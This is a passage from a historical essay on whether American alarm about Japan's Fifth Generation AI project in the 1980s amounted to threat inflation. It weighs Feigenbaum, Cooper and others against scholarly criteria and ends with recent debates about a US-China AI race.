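Garvey's account of Feigenbaum's motive is weaker. He describes Feigenbaum as "starved of funding", but Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that DARPA had funded his group "very strongly" all along, while the National Institutes of Health paid for its computers. The cuts of the early 1970s hurt other researchers far more. Feigenbaum may still have wanted more money for the field as a whole, but he did not need alarm about Japan to keep his own laboratory funded.

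Feigenbaum and McCorduck were still making promises about AI, and they used the threat from Japan to make those promises urgent. A warning that Japan will build intelligent machines frightens only people who believe that somebody can build them, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck had to spend much of their book persuading readers that expert systems were already transforming work.

### Was Feigenbaum sincere?

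Another reading is that Feigenbaum meant what he wrote and was just as overoptimistic about American AI. The Japanese plan resembled ideas his own group already had. In about 1976, he and Lederberg had discussed HYDRA, a machine built from many cheap Intel chips working in parallel, but they did not build it. When Japan announced a project that joined AI to parallel computing, Feigenbaum recalled thinking that "we've been thinking those ideas for five years now". He would naturally have thought a plan so close to his own ideas was likely to work.

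He made the same mistake about companies he had helped to found. By his account in the interview, Teknowledge spent a million dollars rebuilding EMYCIN after a dispute with Stanford over who owned it. By the time its product came out, a modest version for early personal computers sold for $99. IntelliCorp decided to sell software tools rather than solve customers' problems, but the tools didn't sell. Customers used them to learn the technique, then rewrote their programs in ordinary languages. Feigenbaum blamed much of this on poor management and bad strategy, and hardly any of it on the limits of expert systems.

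He also kept promoting expert systems after Japan was no longer useful as a threat. In 1987 he began *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a collection of success stories from companies such as IBM and DuPont, with McCorduck and Nii. In 1994 he praised Japanese companies for adopting the technology so readily, the Stanford University News Service reported. In 2007 he described an ideal AI program that would work out for itself how to meet a user's goals, and thought the field was "not all that far away" from it. He would have had little reason to keep this up for a quarter of a century if he had merely used AI to frighten Congress.

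Feigenbaum's treatment of Japan is harder to defend. He praised the project in Tokyo and then raised the alarm at home, and his book gave little weight to the weaknesses he had seen at ICOT. He was probably sincere about AI but selective in what he reported about Japan. Cooper later admitted using an argument he did not believe, but Feigenbaum made no such admission when he talked about his book.

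### What counts as threat inflation?

Scholars of international relations have mostly studied threat inflation in debates about war. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". By this definition, a wrong prediction is not necessarily threat inflation, because a disinterested analyst can also be wrong, and people can inflate a threat they sincerely believe in.

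Thrall and Cramer group the explanations for threat inflation into four schools, and each fits somebody in the Japanese case:

- Realists think leaders cannot be sure what other countries intend, so they prepare for the worst. What looks like inflation is often a reasonable response to uncertainty. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon official who worried about the project although his colleagues did not, fits this description.
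- Psychological theorists blame errors in reasoning. People interpret new facts to fit what they already expect, and they can sincerely believe something that happens to serve their interests. This is the most likely explanation for Feigenbaum.
- Domestic political theorists look for people who benefit, such as officials who want a bigger budget. Cooper is the obvious example.
- Constructivists argue that a society's history and identity shape what it fears. Dertouzos's comparison with Pearl Harbor would have meant little in a country without that memory.

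Deciding what a disinterested analysis would have justified is the hard part. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, proposed four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution, and any one of them is enough:

1. The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. The speaker gives the worst-case answer to several questions that have little to do with one another.
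3. The speaker accepts weak evidence for the threat but demands strong evidence against it.
4. The argument is circular. Kaufmann's example is the Bush administration's case against Iraq, which used Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

### What could a reader have known in 1983?

By the autumn of 1983, a careful reader could have found most of the important facts in print. JIPDEC's English report was two years old. On 27 September, *Plan for new information media* (1983), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gave the project's budget for the year as 2.72 billion yen. That was about $12 million, roughly a seventh of what Kahn's office at DARPA had received in 1982. MITI wanted 5.45 billion yen for the following year but still had to persuade the Finance Ministry.

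The same reader could have found Schwartz's doubts in the Daily News and Weizenbaum's in The New York Review of Books. There were also real grounds for concern, such as Japan's success in memory chips and its new supercomputers. Together, this evidence supported a forecast of strong Japanese competition in hardware and perhaps in expert systems, with a small chance of something much bigger.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck went well beyond that. They wrote in one place that Japan would gain an "unequivocal advantage" whether or not the project succeeded, which few disinterested experts would have accepted. They also assumed the worst on several separate questions, predicting that America would lose its computer industry, become agrarian and have armed forces without access to the best technology. And they applied a double standard, playing down ICOT's weaknesses while dwelling on America's lack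 of a national plan.

They had independent arguments for the importance of AI, so their reasoning was not really circular. But a circle did develop between governments. Garvey reports that Strategic Computing's budget inspired the even larger ESPRIT programme in Europe. Each new programme could then serve as evidence of a race, even though the programmes were responses to one another.

In their defence, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called the project a gamble, and their book included some of the facts against their case. Their strongest claims were still inflated, even if they believed them.

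### What had changed by 1985?

By the spring of 1985 much more evidence was available, most of it reassuring. The Canadian team had reported modest results, and experts advising the Japanese government had acknowledged that common sense was still an unsolved problem. Fuchi's modest expectations were also in print.

The project was also still small. Ahl reported that it had 42 full-time researchers and a 1984 budget of 5.1 billion yen, or a little over $22 million. That was less than half of what Cooper had requested for the first year of Strategic Computing. The companies had contributed no money, although about 100 of their employees helped part-time.

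Some of the news was good for ICOT. The budget had almost doubled in a year, and ICOT had met most of its first targets. More than half of the researchers planned to stay beyond their original three years. Ahl thought the project had "captured the imagination of the computer industry" in Japan, though the Canadians found little enthusiasm at Fujitsu a few months later. There was therefore good reason to keep watching ICOT, but a disinterested reader would have thought a broad Japanese lead in AI less likely than before.

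Some people did revise their opinions. David Brandin wrote an alarmed letter about the Fifth Generation project in August 1982 as president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists. Garvey calls its tone "hysteric", contrasts it with the sober book that Brandin and a co-author published in 1987, and cites the change as an example of Americans rewriting history. But Brandin was also the lead author of JTECH's 1984 report on Japanese computer science, so he may simply have studied the evidence and corrected an honest error.

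Others continued as before. In April 1985 Miller was still treating supercomputers and the Fifth Generation project as a single challenge.

### What had changed by 1990?

In 1990 nobody could reasonably have expected ICOT to give Japan the lead in AI. JTEC had studied ICOT's project in 1987, and Gamota says that JTEC's 1990 study of advanced computing discussed the project's successes and failures. American interest in AI was also falling after Schwartz's cuts at DARPA.

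Even so, the Los Angeles Times had called the project a "multibillion-dollar effort" in October 1989. By then MITI had spent about 30 billion yen on the first two stages, or no more than $250 million at any exchange rate of the decade. The reporter probably had no reason to exaggerate and was repeating an old estimate, since the planned budget was still easier to find than the actual spending seven years after ICOT opened.

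The wider fear of Japan was then close to its peak, but it rested on much better evidence, above all Japan's lead in chips. JTEC's 1990 prediction that Japan would dominate advanced computing hardware was wrong, but it does not look like threat inflation. The panel had just visited the laboratories, and it rated the United States ahead in software and computer architecture, a concession that people trying to frighten their readers rarely make.

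### Inflation, error and precaution

A government can reasonably pay to guard against an unlikely danger. A programme is worth its cost when that cost is less than the probability of the loss, multiplied by the size of the loss and the share of it the programme would prevent. For example, a $1 billion programme that would prevent half of a possible $100 billion loss is worth paying for if the probability of the loss is above 2 per cent. If the programme would prevent only a twentieth of the loss, the probability has to be above 20 per cent.

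A supporter of Strategic Computing could therefore have told Congress that Japan would probably fail and that the programme was still worth funding as a precaution. That would have been an honest argument. A speaker who overstates *p* to win the vote is inflating the threat. Speakers can also exaggerate *r*, and hardly anyone in 1983 asked how much an American AI programme would do to protect computer and chip makers.

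This table applies the distinction to some of the main claims and decisions:

| Claim or decision | Date | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan will take the lead in supercomputers (Lax panel) | 1982 | Honest error | Japanese machines were about to match American ones |
| Japan will gain an "unequivocal advantage" (Feigenbaum and McCorduck) | 1983 | Inflation, probably sincere | They knew how uncertain the project was |
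| Japan as the "arch-enemies" in AI (Cooper) | 1983 | Deliberate inflation | He privately thought Japan was far behind |
| Japan threatens the whole US computer industry (Fuqua) | 1983 | Inflation | Supercomputers were about 1 per cent of the business |
| More money for parallel computing and for training researchers | 1983 | Justified precaution | Both were useful whatever Japan did |
| Canada will slip into underdevelopment without a programme (Canadian team) | 1984 | Inflation | The team had just found modest results in Japan |
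| Japan will dominate advanced computing hardware (JTEC panel) | 1990 | Honest error | Japan had been gaining for a decade |

The verdict on the Lax panel applies to its forecast, not its figures, because the panel overstated the Superspeed project's target by mistake. Feigenbaum and McCorduck are the hardest to judge, because they could point to experts who agreed with them, but they claimed to know the outcome of research that nobody had done yet.

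Thrall and Cramer mention a view that leaders may need to exaggerate threats to win support for bold policies. The American programme might have been smaller without Japan. But exaggeration also affected how DARPA spent the money. Because officials had described a race, they needed concrete goals, so they promised Congress working vehicles and reasoning machines by fixed dates. A calmer case for basic research would have made it easier to support the work without deadlines that McCarthy wanted.

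The Japanese case also differs from the cases of threat inflation that scholars usually study. *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh 2007) examines early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the 2003 war against Iraq. In all three, an administration had to make its case. Kaufmann thinks critics of the Iraq war failed partly because the White House controlled the intelligence and had more authority. In 1983 Reagan's science adviser publicly rejected the direst predictions about Japan, and Japan welcomed foreign visitors to its laboratory. Critics of the alarm could see the evidence and publish their views. They were often right, but Congress paid more attention to Feigenbaum.

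### Recent arguments about an AI race

Several recent papers argue that false beliefs about a rival are again driving policy, this time between the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the idea of a race between the two countries for global dominance largely "a fiction", promoted mostly in the West and often by people who benefit from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led Americans to sacrifice regulation at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the case for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, depends on the assumption that rivals are racing to build it too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing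 to superintelligence". In the 1980s, by contrast, Japan really was trying to build reasoning machines, and the mistake was to think that the technology would soon work. AI now works well enough to do much of the engineering on its own successors, and the dispute is about China's intentions.
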